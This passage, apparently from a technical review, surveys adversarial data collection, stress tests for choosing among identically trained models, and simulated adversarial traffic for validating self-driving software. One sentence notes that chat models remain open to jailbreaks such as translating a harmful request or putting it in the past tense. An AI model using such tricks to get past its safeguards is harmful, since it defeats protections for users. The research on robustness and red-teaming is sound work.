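Wallace and colleagues attribute the gain on the ten passages partly to variety. Statements written to fool the updated model contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in an equally large sample of ordinary statements. The statements written to fool the model were also longer, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1, and had more complex grammar.

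They also contained fewer annotation artefacts, which are accidental clues in how people write examples. To measure these, the researchers trained a model to judge the statements without the passages. It was right on 75.4% of ordinary statements and 69.7% of those written against the updated model. Part of this gap reflects the balance of labels, since a model that always answered "does not follow" would be right on 58.5% of the ordinary set and 54.6% of the other. The clues therefore raised accuracy by about 17 points on the ordinary set and 15 on the other.

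Another artefact is word overlap. When a statement shares nearly all its words with the passage, a model can learn to predict that the statement follows from it. Among such statements, 54.2% did follow in the ordinary set and 47.3% in the updated-model set. HANS tests for this reliance on overlap, but scores on it did not improve. A few thousand new examples in which the clue is less reliable may not be enough to undo what the model learned from a much larger dataset.

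### How the two studies fit together

The two headline results, which seem to conflict, come from different conditions. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage and tested the models on other passages, often from other fields. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 statements per passage and tested the models on the same passages. Ordinary data also did better in the Wallace study while the training sets were small.

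One explanation is that unusual examples become more useful once a model has learned the usual ones. In a small training set, they displace ordinary examples that the model could still learn from. As the set grows, additional ordinary examples mostly repeat what the model has already learned, while an example that fools it can still teach it something new. This wouldn't explain why RoBERTa got worse when Kaushik and colleagues added questions BERT got wrong to 23,100 existing questions. The skewed mix of questions may have mattered more there.

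Neither study showed a general gain on new distributions. Wallace and colleagues' evidence on this point is limited, because a model can learn only so much about language from ten passages, and ordinary data about those passages didn't help on HANS or MNLI either. A stronger test would run many rounds of attacks over thousands of passages.

Nie and others built Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset, through three rounds of attacks on inference models. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Nie's team found that more rounds improved accuracy on adversarial examples, and that training on a mixture of original and adversarial data also improved results on the original tests.

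### More favourable results from question answering

Bartolo and colleagues had reported better transfer in *Beat the AI*. They trained models on either 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions or 10,000 questions that had fooled one of three models. Both sets of questions were about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, unlike exact match.

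| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

Natural Questions is the better test of transfer, because its creators did not use a model to select difficult questions. Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, the weakest model, improved RoBERTa's score on Natural Questions by four points, but the benefit disappeared as the model being fooled got stronger. The researchers suggest that people have to write less typical questions to fool a stronger model. If so, the failures that developers find will become less representative of ordinary use as their models improve.

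Adding the full SQuAD training set removed the loss on SQuAD. RoBERTa then scored between 86.5 and 86.7 with any of the adversarial sets, compared with 86.3 without them. The comparison was not randomised, because the ordinary questions came from an older project. The two kinds of question therefore differed in their writers and instructions as well as in whether a model was present.

A later experiment did assign writers at random, and its results still favoured adversarial data. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 adversarial questions and 2,000 ordinary ones, and trained ELECTRA on each set. Its average F1 on the MRQA datasets was 58.8 with adversarial questions and 52.0 with ordinary ones, while its score on SQuAD was slightly lower with adversarial questions (85.0 against 85.7).

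This result conflicts with Kaushik and colleagues' result on the same collection of datasets. The researchers note that their training sets were small and say adversarial data helps more when data are scarce, but Wallace and colleagues found the reverse on their task. The two question-answering experiments also differed in the passages used and the models attacked.

Another difference is that the writers in *Models in the Loop* fooled their model, which had already been through adversarial training, with only 1.9% of their questions. The gain must therefore have come mainly from questions that the model answered correctly, perhaps because trying to fool it made people write more varied questions. This fits with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that a random sample of adversarial writers' questions was better training data than only the questions that fooled the model.

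In the same experiment, some writers had help from a second model that suggested questions. In one version, these writers fooled the target model with 9.5% of their questions, five times as often as unaided writers. But ELECTRA transferred less well to the MRQA datasets after training on these questions, averaging 55.5 compared with 58.8 after training on questions from unaided adversarial writers.

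### Old attacks and new attackers

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), the same six researchers also tested whether a model that does well on old questions written to fool a model is harder to fool with new ones. They randomly assigned people to write questions to fool one of four versions of RoBERTa. The table compares how successful these people were with each version's F1 score on the older questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

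| Training data | F1 on old attacks | Success rate of new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and 30,000 human-written adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus about 315,000 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus a further 1.5 million machine-written questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the human-written adversarial questions doubled the model's score on old attacks but lowered the new attackers' success rate by only three points. The first batch of machine-written questions halved that success rate, though it raised the score on old attacks only slightly. The score on old attacks was therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform against new ones.

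Training on the first batch of machine-written questions also improved results on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets. But the batch made the training set almost four times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adversarial questions from the effect of more data.

All these experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, which were far smaller and learned from much less text than today's language models. Training chat models on attacks still gives them limited protection against other attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes this to small, fixed training sets, which leave models vulnerable to tricks as simple as translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense.

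### What happens to confidence

The studies above measured accuracy but not calibration. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, measured both on natural language inference, comparing models trained on ordinary examples, adversarial examples, and a mixture. Models trained on ordinary examples and on adversarial examples did not clearly differ in accuracy, but the model trained only on adversarial examples was considerably more overconfident and worse calibrated, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the problem.

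An ambiguous input is one on which careful readers disagree. If 60 out of 100 people think a statement follows from a passage, a model that matches human judgement should give that answer a probability of about 60%. A model that gives it 95% is overconfident by 35 percentage points, even though it picked the majority's answer.

Li and Michael describe two ways adversarial collection could distort a model's confidence. Looking for cases where a person disagrees with the model may bring in too many ambiguous examples, and then removing the examples on which people disagree may leave too few ambiguous ones. Wallace and colleagues, for example, kept a statement only if all three checkers agreed on its label or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. This and their other checks removed 37% of the statements written against the updated model and 30% of the ordinary ones. A model trained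 on the remaining statements is unlikely to learn that some questions have no clear answer.

People who write and check adversarial text keep the examples that are hard for the model but clear to human readers, so training on their labels still rewards high confidence. This could explain why confidence rose here, although adversarial training usually lowers it in image classifiers.

The ordinary and adversarial examples came from separate projects, so the adversarial method may not account for the whole difference. Li and Michael later clarified that their ordinary model had trained on all the non-adversarial data used for the models that Adversarial NLI's writers first attacked. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee good calibration on ambiguous inputs either. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested two models trained on MNLI against 3,113 examples, each labelled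 by 100 people. Both models were severely overconfident, and corrections fitted to the majority's answers still left calibration errors of 10% to 12%. Corrections that accounted for disagreement among the labellers worked much better, so a developer who wants calibrated confidence on such questions has reason to keep those disagreements in the data.

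## Choosing between identical models with stress tests

In some of the question-answering experiments, retraining on failures made models worse on new material. A developer can avoid that risk by using stress tests to choose among several models from the same training recipe, without retraining any of them. This can work only if the models differ in ways that ordinary testing misses. D'Amour and colleagues found that they often do. They call such a recipe underspecified because the training data leave open which rule a model learns, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine it.

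### How far identical models diverge

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, and ran its final stage of training 30 times with different random starting values. The table gives the copies' average accuracy and its standard deviation. The corruptions are at their highest severity. ObjectNet contains real photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

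| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. The copies differed much less on ObjectNet.

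Language models can differ even more on stress tests. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, and every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the part of the HANS stress test that checks whether a model wrongly treats "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor."

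D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test set. There were only 287 of them, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

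Another model predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions, although a model that had learned only physiology should have changed its predictions little. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

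### How a developer would choose

A developer could turn these differences into a selection procedure:

1. Train several candidates with the same recipe and different seeds.
2. Discard any that do clearly worse on ordinary data.
3. List the conditions the product has to handle and build a stress test for each.
4. Measure accuracy and calibration on every test, and pick a winner by a rule fixed in advance.
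5. Measure the winner again on fresh examples.
6. Release that exact model, and repeat the procedure after any retraining.

The last step matters because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its architecture. The first step can take fairly little compute, since copies of BiT diverged despite sharing the same pretraining, as did copies of the retinal network. But rerunning only the final stage of training limits the choice. When the researchers pretrained BERT five times and trained each version further with 20 seeds, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other on several stress tests.

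The tests in step 3 can also come from expert knowledge. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, examines models that violate requirements clinicians expect them to meet. For instance, a developer might reject any candidate whose predicted risk falls when a known warning sign gets worse.

Step 2 can remove the best candidate. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks that classify tissue images, stopping after different amounts of training. Within nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. They found similar patterns, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. A developer who expects a large shift should therefore accept some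 loss of ordinary accuracy when drawing up the shortlist.

### Whether one stress test predicts another

The model with the best stress-test score will be more robust after release only if that score predicts how it behaves in the conditions where it is used. Among identical models, the evidence for this is mostly discouraging. D'Amour and colleagues found weak correlations between scores on different corruptions, both among the ResNet-50s and among the BiT models. None was clearly different from zero, although a modest correlation could easily go undetected with 30 or 50 models.

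Their 100 BERT models gave a similar result. Scores on HANS correlated at between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on the other language stress tests, which covered problems such as spelling errors, negation and numerical reasoning. Scores on two versions of the same test, such as spelling errors in familiar and unfamiliar kinds of writing, correlated at about 0.8. Picking the BERT model that performs best on misspellings would therefore help with misspellings in new kinds of text, but probably not with swapped subjects and objects.

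A larger experiment is less likely to miss a correlation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 identical ResNet-18s on ImageNet and compared their scores on five test sets. For nine of the ten pairs of test sets, one score explained less than 1% of the variation in the other. For the remaining pair, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it explained 14%. Both of those sets contain many sketch-like pictures.

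The possible gain was also small. The networks' underlying accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so a developer who always picked the best of 20 would gain about half a point. Choosing among seeds may help more with heavy pixelation or the HANS sentences, where the candidates differ far more.

Researchers have found much better predictors of accuracy under shift when comparing models of different designs. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy under shift often has a linear relationship with ordinary accuracy. This relationship can't help choose between candidates with the same ordinary accuracy, because it predicts the same accuracy under shift for all of them.

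*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts accuracy under a new condition without labels from it, using how often pairs of models give the same answer. This agreement rate often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement ranked models with a correlation of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, even though the models were badly calibrated on both. But a line fitted across models gives the same estimate for candidates with equal ordinary accuracy, so it can't help choose between them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates based only on the tested model's own outputs become less reliable under shift, and adds a second, more general model as a guide.

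### Simulating the hospital's own scanner

If a stress test predicts performance only under similar conditions, the developer can try to make the test resemble the conditions where the model will be used. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained a generator to redraw a patient's X-ray as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken it, while keeping the anatomy largely the same. They also trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on each of two manufacturers' images, and compared how much performance changed on the redrawn images with how much it changed on real images from the other manufacturer's scanner.

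The two changes had a correlation of 0.93. Among five simple alterations, sharpening the image had the highest correlation, at only 0.30. In a similar test on mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and tests on the redrawn images underestimated how much some scanners would hurt performance.

The 0.93 correlation is less useful for choosing a model than it looks. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, so a test that predicted those directions correctly would produce a high correlation even if it couldn't rank classifiers facing the same move. The paper also reports a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.49, which means the test ordered about 114 of the 153 pairs of classifiers correctly. Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare opposite moves, and the test probably got all of these right because it always predicted the direction correctly. That leaves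 about 33 correct out of the 72 pairs facing the same move, which is no better than chance.

By the same calculation, the method did better in another experiment, where the researchers trained on one sex and tested on the other. It ordered at least 49 of the 72 relevant pairs correctly. Simulation may therefore be good at warning a developer that a new scanner will cause trouble, and less dependable for choosing the candidate that will handle it best. Training the generator also requires images from the new scanner, though they don't need diagnoses.

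### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Even when a stress test matches the conditions of use exactly, the top score overstates the winner's ability. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates whose true accuracy in fog averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and tests each on 400 foggy photographs. If errors are independent, chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 74.7%. The part of its lead that will remain on fresh photographs is:

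$$\text{real lead} = \text{measured lead} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{chance}}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the spread in true accuracy and $\sigma_{\text{chance}}$ is the spread caused by the limited number of photographs. With 400 photographs the fraction is 0.16, so a lead of 4.7 points shrinks to 0.7. The last column assumes that the developer needs a model for snow rather than fog, and that true accuracy in snow also varies by 1 point and has a correlation of 0.3 with true accuracy in fog.

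| Foggy photographs | Lead on the test | Lead on fresh foggy photographs | Lead in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |

Training 200 candidates instead of 20 would raise the winner's lead on the small test to 6.9 points, but its real lead to only 1.1. Adding photographs would help much more than adding candidates.

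The example is somewhat pessimistic, because all the candidates are tested on the same photographs and so share some of the chance error. On CIFAR-10, Jordan found that this simple formula overstated the variance due to chance by a factor of about 2.5. With that correction, the winner's lead on the small test would be 3.3 points, of which 1.1 would be real.

Sometimes a model's lead on a test is almost entirely due to chance. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, split the test set in half, and found that the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Choosing a seed by its ordinary test score is therefore close to useless. The differences on pixelated photographs are mostly real, because chance could account for less than 0.2 of the 2.4 points of spread on a test set of 50,000 images.

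Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, argue against choosing the best seed. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no change within a set limit alters the model's answer. Ten networks that classify handwritten digits had nearly the same accuracy, but at one limit their certified robustness averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 29 points. Ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars varied less, by up to 12 points.

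Le and Cao then split the test images in half to see whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. For the digits, the correlation between halves was at least 0.97, which supports choosing by seed, at least for new digits of the same kind. For Mars, it fell as low as 0.31. But each half contained only 50 images, and for most of the limits tested, chance could explain much of the spread between the Mars networks. The low correlation may mean the test was too small to choose between the networks, rather than that they were equally robust.

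The researchers also object that choosing a seed treats luck as a design decision. This is a good objection to a paper claiming that its training method is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a related point about medical imaging, where variation between seeds means that more evidence is needed to show that one method beats another. But a developer releases one particular model and can reasonably choose it because its robustness has held up on fresh data.

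### When every candidate fails

Choosing a model by stress test also works only if at least one candidate passes. Young, Fernandez and colleagues built several classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do (*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, 2021). They then rotated or flipped the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Across the test sets, these changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of the lesions, even though training had included the same kinds of change.

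Ordinary variation in how people take photographs could also change a classifier's decision. In one set of images from a veterans' hospital, 79 lesions had more than one photograph from the same visit. For 24 of them, the main classifier's decision depended on which photograph it was given. The other classifiers had similar weaknesses, even though some were trained on different kinds of image, so choosing among them would not have solved the problem.

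Young and colleagues also found that every classifier was worse calibrated on every test set than on the validation images they had used to correct its confidence with temperature scaling. Judging by its confidence, the main classifier should have been right 90.7% of the time on the hospital's photographs, but it was right 77.2% of the time. It was also as confident when it called two unfamiliar skin conditions melanoma as it was on real melanomas. The researchers recommend calibrating a model on samples from the patients it will serve.

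When candidates differ in calibration, a developer may need data from the new condition to notice. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their retinal networks and found that their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models that combine images and text, found that the effect of the seed on calibration depends heavily on the model. For two of the more sensitive models, the standard deviations of the ECE across seeds were 2.5 and 1.5 percentage points. These figures are rough because each model had only three seeds, but differences of that size could matter when a hospital sets a confidence threshold.

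### Choosing one model or averaging them all

A developer who has trained many candidates could also keep them all and average their predictions. D'Amour and colleagues used their 50 ResNet-50s to compare averaging with choosing a single network. Averaging improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and helped on the stress tests. On pixelated images, though, the best single network beat the average of all 50, because averaging mixed its predictions with those of many worse ones.

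The researchers identified that network from its score on the same pixelated images used in the comparison, which favours choosing one network over averaging several. The result shows what a developer could gain by knowing in advance that images would be pixelated. A good score on pixelation is a weak predictor of performance on blur or contrast, so averaging is safer when the developer doesn't know which shift to expect, provided the product can run several networks.

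## Simulated rare events in driving and robotics

A developer who chooses a model by stress test has to know which conditions to test. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a self-driving car, and dangerous situations are too rare to wait for on the road. Developers therefore run the driving software in a simulator and use a search procedure to look for situations in which the car crashes. The search can vary the behaviour of other road users, the weather, or errors in the car's sensors.

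An unrestricted search of simulated traffic can easily produce crashes, since a simulated lorry can always swerve into the car. The better methods therefore account for how likely each situation is in normal traffic. Developers can use the results to measure how often a fixed driving program fails, or to retrain it on the situations found.

### Finding the likeliest failure

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a search for the most likely path to a failure, and applies it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop. At each time step, the search program picks an action for the environment, such as a pedestrian's next movement or a sensor error. The simulator carries out the action, lets the tested system respond, and returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The search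 program learns from these results by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Its goal is:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t)\quad\text{such that}\quad s_T\in E$$

Here $a_t$ is the environment's action at step *t*, $s_t$ is the situation at that step, and *E* is the set of failures, such as collisions. The search doesn't require knowledge of the tested system's internal workings.

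*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than an older search method, with less effort. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and repeatedly finds the same kinds. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

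The method estimates the probability of one failure, which can be a poor guide to the overall failure rate. Suppose one driving program can fail in a single way, with a probability of 1 in a million per trip, and another can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The first program's most likely failure is more probable than any of the second's, but the second program fails 100 times as often overall.

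### Measuring the crash rate faster

Measuring the overall crash rate by ordinary driving is slow. US drivers average about 1.9 crashes per million miles, so by the earlier rule for failure-free tests, a developer would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that a car is at least as safe.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, sped this up by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous and correcting for it afterwards. Most simulated vehicles drive normally, but a neural network occasionally makes one of them do something risky, such as cutting in. The correction is called importance sampling:

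$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in test } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

*P* is the probability of the events $x_i$ in normal traffic, *q* is their probability in the test traffic, and *n* is the number of tests. If a certain cut-in happens once in 10,000 normal drives but in half of the tests, a crash that it causes counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as every crash that could happen in normal traffic could also happen in the test traffic.

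The network has to learn which risky manoeuvres make the estimate most precise, and almost all driving data are useless for this because they show nothing dangerous. "Dense" reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments and trains on the rest. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway, it skipped 99.8% of time steps.

Feng and colleagues needed 190 million tests in normal simulated traffic to estimate the crash rate in that experiment to within 30% at 90% confidence, but only about 91,000 in the adversarial traffic. The car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 adversarial tests, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million normal ones, so each adversarial crash counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The adversarial traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, which had not been used to train it.

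Without such weights, researchers can't convert a bad result in adversarial traffic into a crash rate. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) found that two driving networks did notably worse on 500 recorded stretches of road when nearby vehicles behaved adversarially. This result exposes weaknesses in the networks but doesn't show how often they would lead to crashes in ordinary traffic.

### Retraining the driver

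In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of training the same driving policy, the program that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. They used 500 recorded scenes with complex interactions from a Waymo dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing.

Closed-loop adversarial training changes the path of one other vehicle in each recorded scene. A motion-forecasting model generates 32 plausible paths for that vehicle. The method compares them with the policy's five most recent drives through the scene and picks the path that best combines plausibility with a high chance of collision. The policy then trains on the altered scene, and the attacks change as it improves.

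| Traffic in training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in generated traffic | Share of route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training (CAT) | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

CAT reduced crashes by about a third, both in recorded traffic and in traffic with attacks that CAT generated. The recorded traffic is the better test of transfer because CAT didn't generate it. But these recordings were selected for complex interactions, so they resemble the attacks more than an average drive would.

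Training on rule-based attacks produced an overcautious policy that covered less ground and so had fewer chances to crash, which makes these attacks seem nearly as effective as CAT. Dividing crashes by the share of the route completed gives roughly 0.27 crashes per full route after training on recordings alone, 0.25 after rule-based attacks and 0.19 after CAT.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) repeated the comparison with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random seeds for each. It also introduced ADV-0, a method whose attacks are designed to lower the policy's whole reward, including progress and comfort, instead of only causing collisions. The table gives average crash rates. None of the policies had trained against SAGE, so it is a held-out attack for all of them.

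| Traffic in training | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | ADV-0 attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 33.1% | 31.2% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Every kind of adversarial training helped against the held-out attack and at least slightly in recorded traffic. The benefits transferred more consistently than those of adversarial training for image classifiers, though all the tests used the same simulator and source of recordings.

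CAT's benefit in recorded traffic was only 2.6 points here, compared with 6.5 in the original study. Results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of almost 3 points. If that variation is roughly normal, a developer who trained one policy with CAT and one without would see no benefit about a quarter of the time.

The policy learned more from ADV-0's attacks when ADV-0 sometimes chose milder paths than when it always chose the most damaging one. Kireev and colleagues found something similar with images, where small attacks improved accuracy on corrupted photographs more than large ones did.

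The ADV-0 paper also tests policies on recordings of rare, dangerous real events, such as near-collisions and hard braking. When surrounding traffic reacted to the car, policies trained on recordings alone had near misses in 89.5% of these scenes, compared with 83.0% after training with CAT and 63.5% after training with ADV-0. A crash doesn't count as a near miss, so a policy could lower this figure by crashing more. But the average shortest time to collision also rose, from 0.59 seconds to 0.83 with CAT and 0.99 with ADV-0, which suggests the improvement was real.

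Retraining can also create new failures. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, one of Feng's co-authors, describes a "seesaw problem" in which developers train a system to fix one fault, and then another side of that fault or an entirely new one appears. Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing could help find these failures, because it searches for situations in which one system, such as the new version, fails and another, such as the old version, doesn't.

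Liu's group found that training on both crashes and near misses works better than training on crashes alone. Near misses are about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulation, and they include examples of successful escapes. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety on its Mcity test track, but its announcement doesn't include the crash rates behind that figure.

### Trajectory predictors under planned shifts

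A self-driving car also has to predict where other vehicles and pedestrians will go. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tested how well such predictors cope with unfamiliar scenes. They divided about 45,000 Waymo scenes in three ways, each time keeping one kind of scene out of training:

- *BackgroundAgents* holds out the scenes with the most road users that are irrelevant to the car, and removes those road users from the test. Ideally, the predictions would not change.
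- *EgoSafeShift* holds out the 15% of scenes that pose the most danger to the car.
- *Environments* holds out unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight corridors.

The researchers trained four transformer-based predictors and a naive one that used only the car's own past movement. Each predictor outputs six possible paths, and the main error is the distance between the true final position and the end of the closest path. With a random split, this error differed by about 1% or less between validation and test scenes. Under the planned shifts, the four transformers' errors rose by 21% to 27% on *BackgroundAgents*, 8% to 21% on *EgoSafeShift* and 8% to 37% on *Environments*. On *EgoSafeShift*, their predicted paths also came too close to another road user's true path 21% to 45% more often.

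Navarro and colleagues summarise each predictor with two scores. Both divide a reference error by the predictor's error, so higher is better:

$$\text{score} = \text{average over error measures of }\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference}_{\text{seen}}}{\text{error}_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{\text{reference}_{\text{unseen}}}{\text{error}_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

For *quality*, the reference is the naive predictor's error on the same scenes. For *stability*, it is the predictor's own error when the researchers split the scenes at random. Averaged over the three shifts, the scores are:

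| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. The naive predictor is the most stable because its accuracy is already too low to fall much, so a developer who chose by stability alone would pick the worst predictor.

The stability score also depends on how hard the scenes are. Wayformer's final-position error was 11% higher on the dangerous scenes than on the familiar ones, yet it scored 1.03 on *EgoSafeShift*, which looks like no loss. The score combines both sets, and holding out the dangerous scenes had made the familiar set easier. The researchers trained each predictor only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to the random seed.

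The benchmark doesn't include predictors retrained on failures, so it doesn't yet show whether the benefits of such retraining carry over to other shifts. Developers can use it to test this on shifts they chose beforehand.

### Predicted probabilities

The two retraining comparisons measured crashes, progress and driving style, but not whether the policies could tell how likely a crash was.

Adversarial traffic could distort predictions of crash risk. In Feng and colleagues' basic experiment, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in adversarial traffic as in normal traffic. A risk model calibrated on the adversarial tests would overestimate the average risk in normal traffic by the same factor, unless its developer applied the importance weights during training. *SAFER* (2026) includes an experiment on how reliably a driving model predicts which upcoming situations are unsafe.

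One error measure in *ControlledShifts*, BrierFDE, involves probabilities. It adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final-position error, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to its closest path. Subtracting the final-position error from the published BrierFDE leaves the average penalty. Wayformer's penalty rose from 0.48 on familiar scenes to 0.54 on the *BackgroundAgents* test, so the predictor gave less probability to its closest path. AutoBot's penalty was about 0.694, or (5/6)², in every condition. AutoBot apparently gave each of its six paths the same probability, so its probabilities didn't indicate which path to expect.

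The penalty still doesn't measure calibration. When several paths are about equally likely, even a well-calibrated predictor gives the correct one a low probability and receives a large penalty.

### From simulation to the road

The accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the adversarial tests give the same average result as normal *simulated* traffic. They assume that this traffic represents real traffic because they built it from recordings of real driving. Their simulation varied other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather.

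They narrowed the gap by driving a real car on two empty test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. They reached the required precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track with normal traffic. Those numbers imply a crash rate in normal traffic of slightly more than one per million tests.

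*TeraSim* (2025) reports a very different result for Autoware's planning software. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the software crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The two estimates would agree only if each of Feng's track tests had been about half a metre long. The studies used different software versions, roads and traffic, so both could be right about their own conditions, but a developer can't quote either figure as Autoware's crash rate on public roads. *TeraSim* also gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so its figure excludes crashes caused by faulty perception.

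Unrealistic traffic can distort retraining as well as measurement. Navarro and colleagues warn that a predictor may do badly in simulated attacks because the vehicles move implausibly, not because the predictor has a real weakness. A policy retrained on such attacks could learn to avoid dangers that don't exist.

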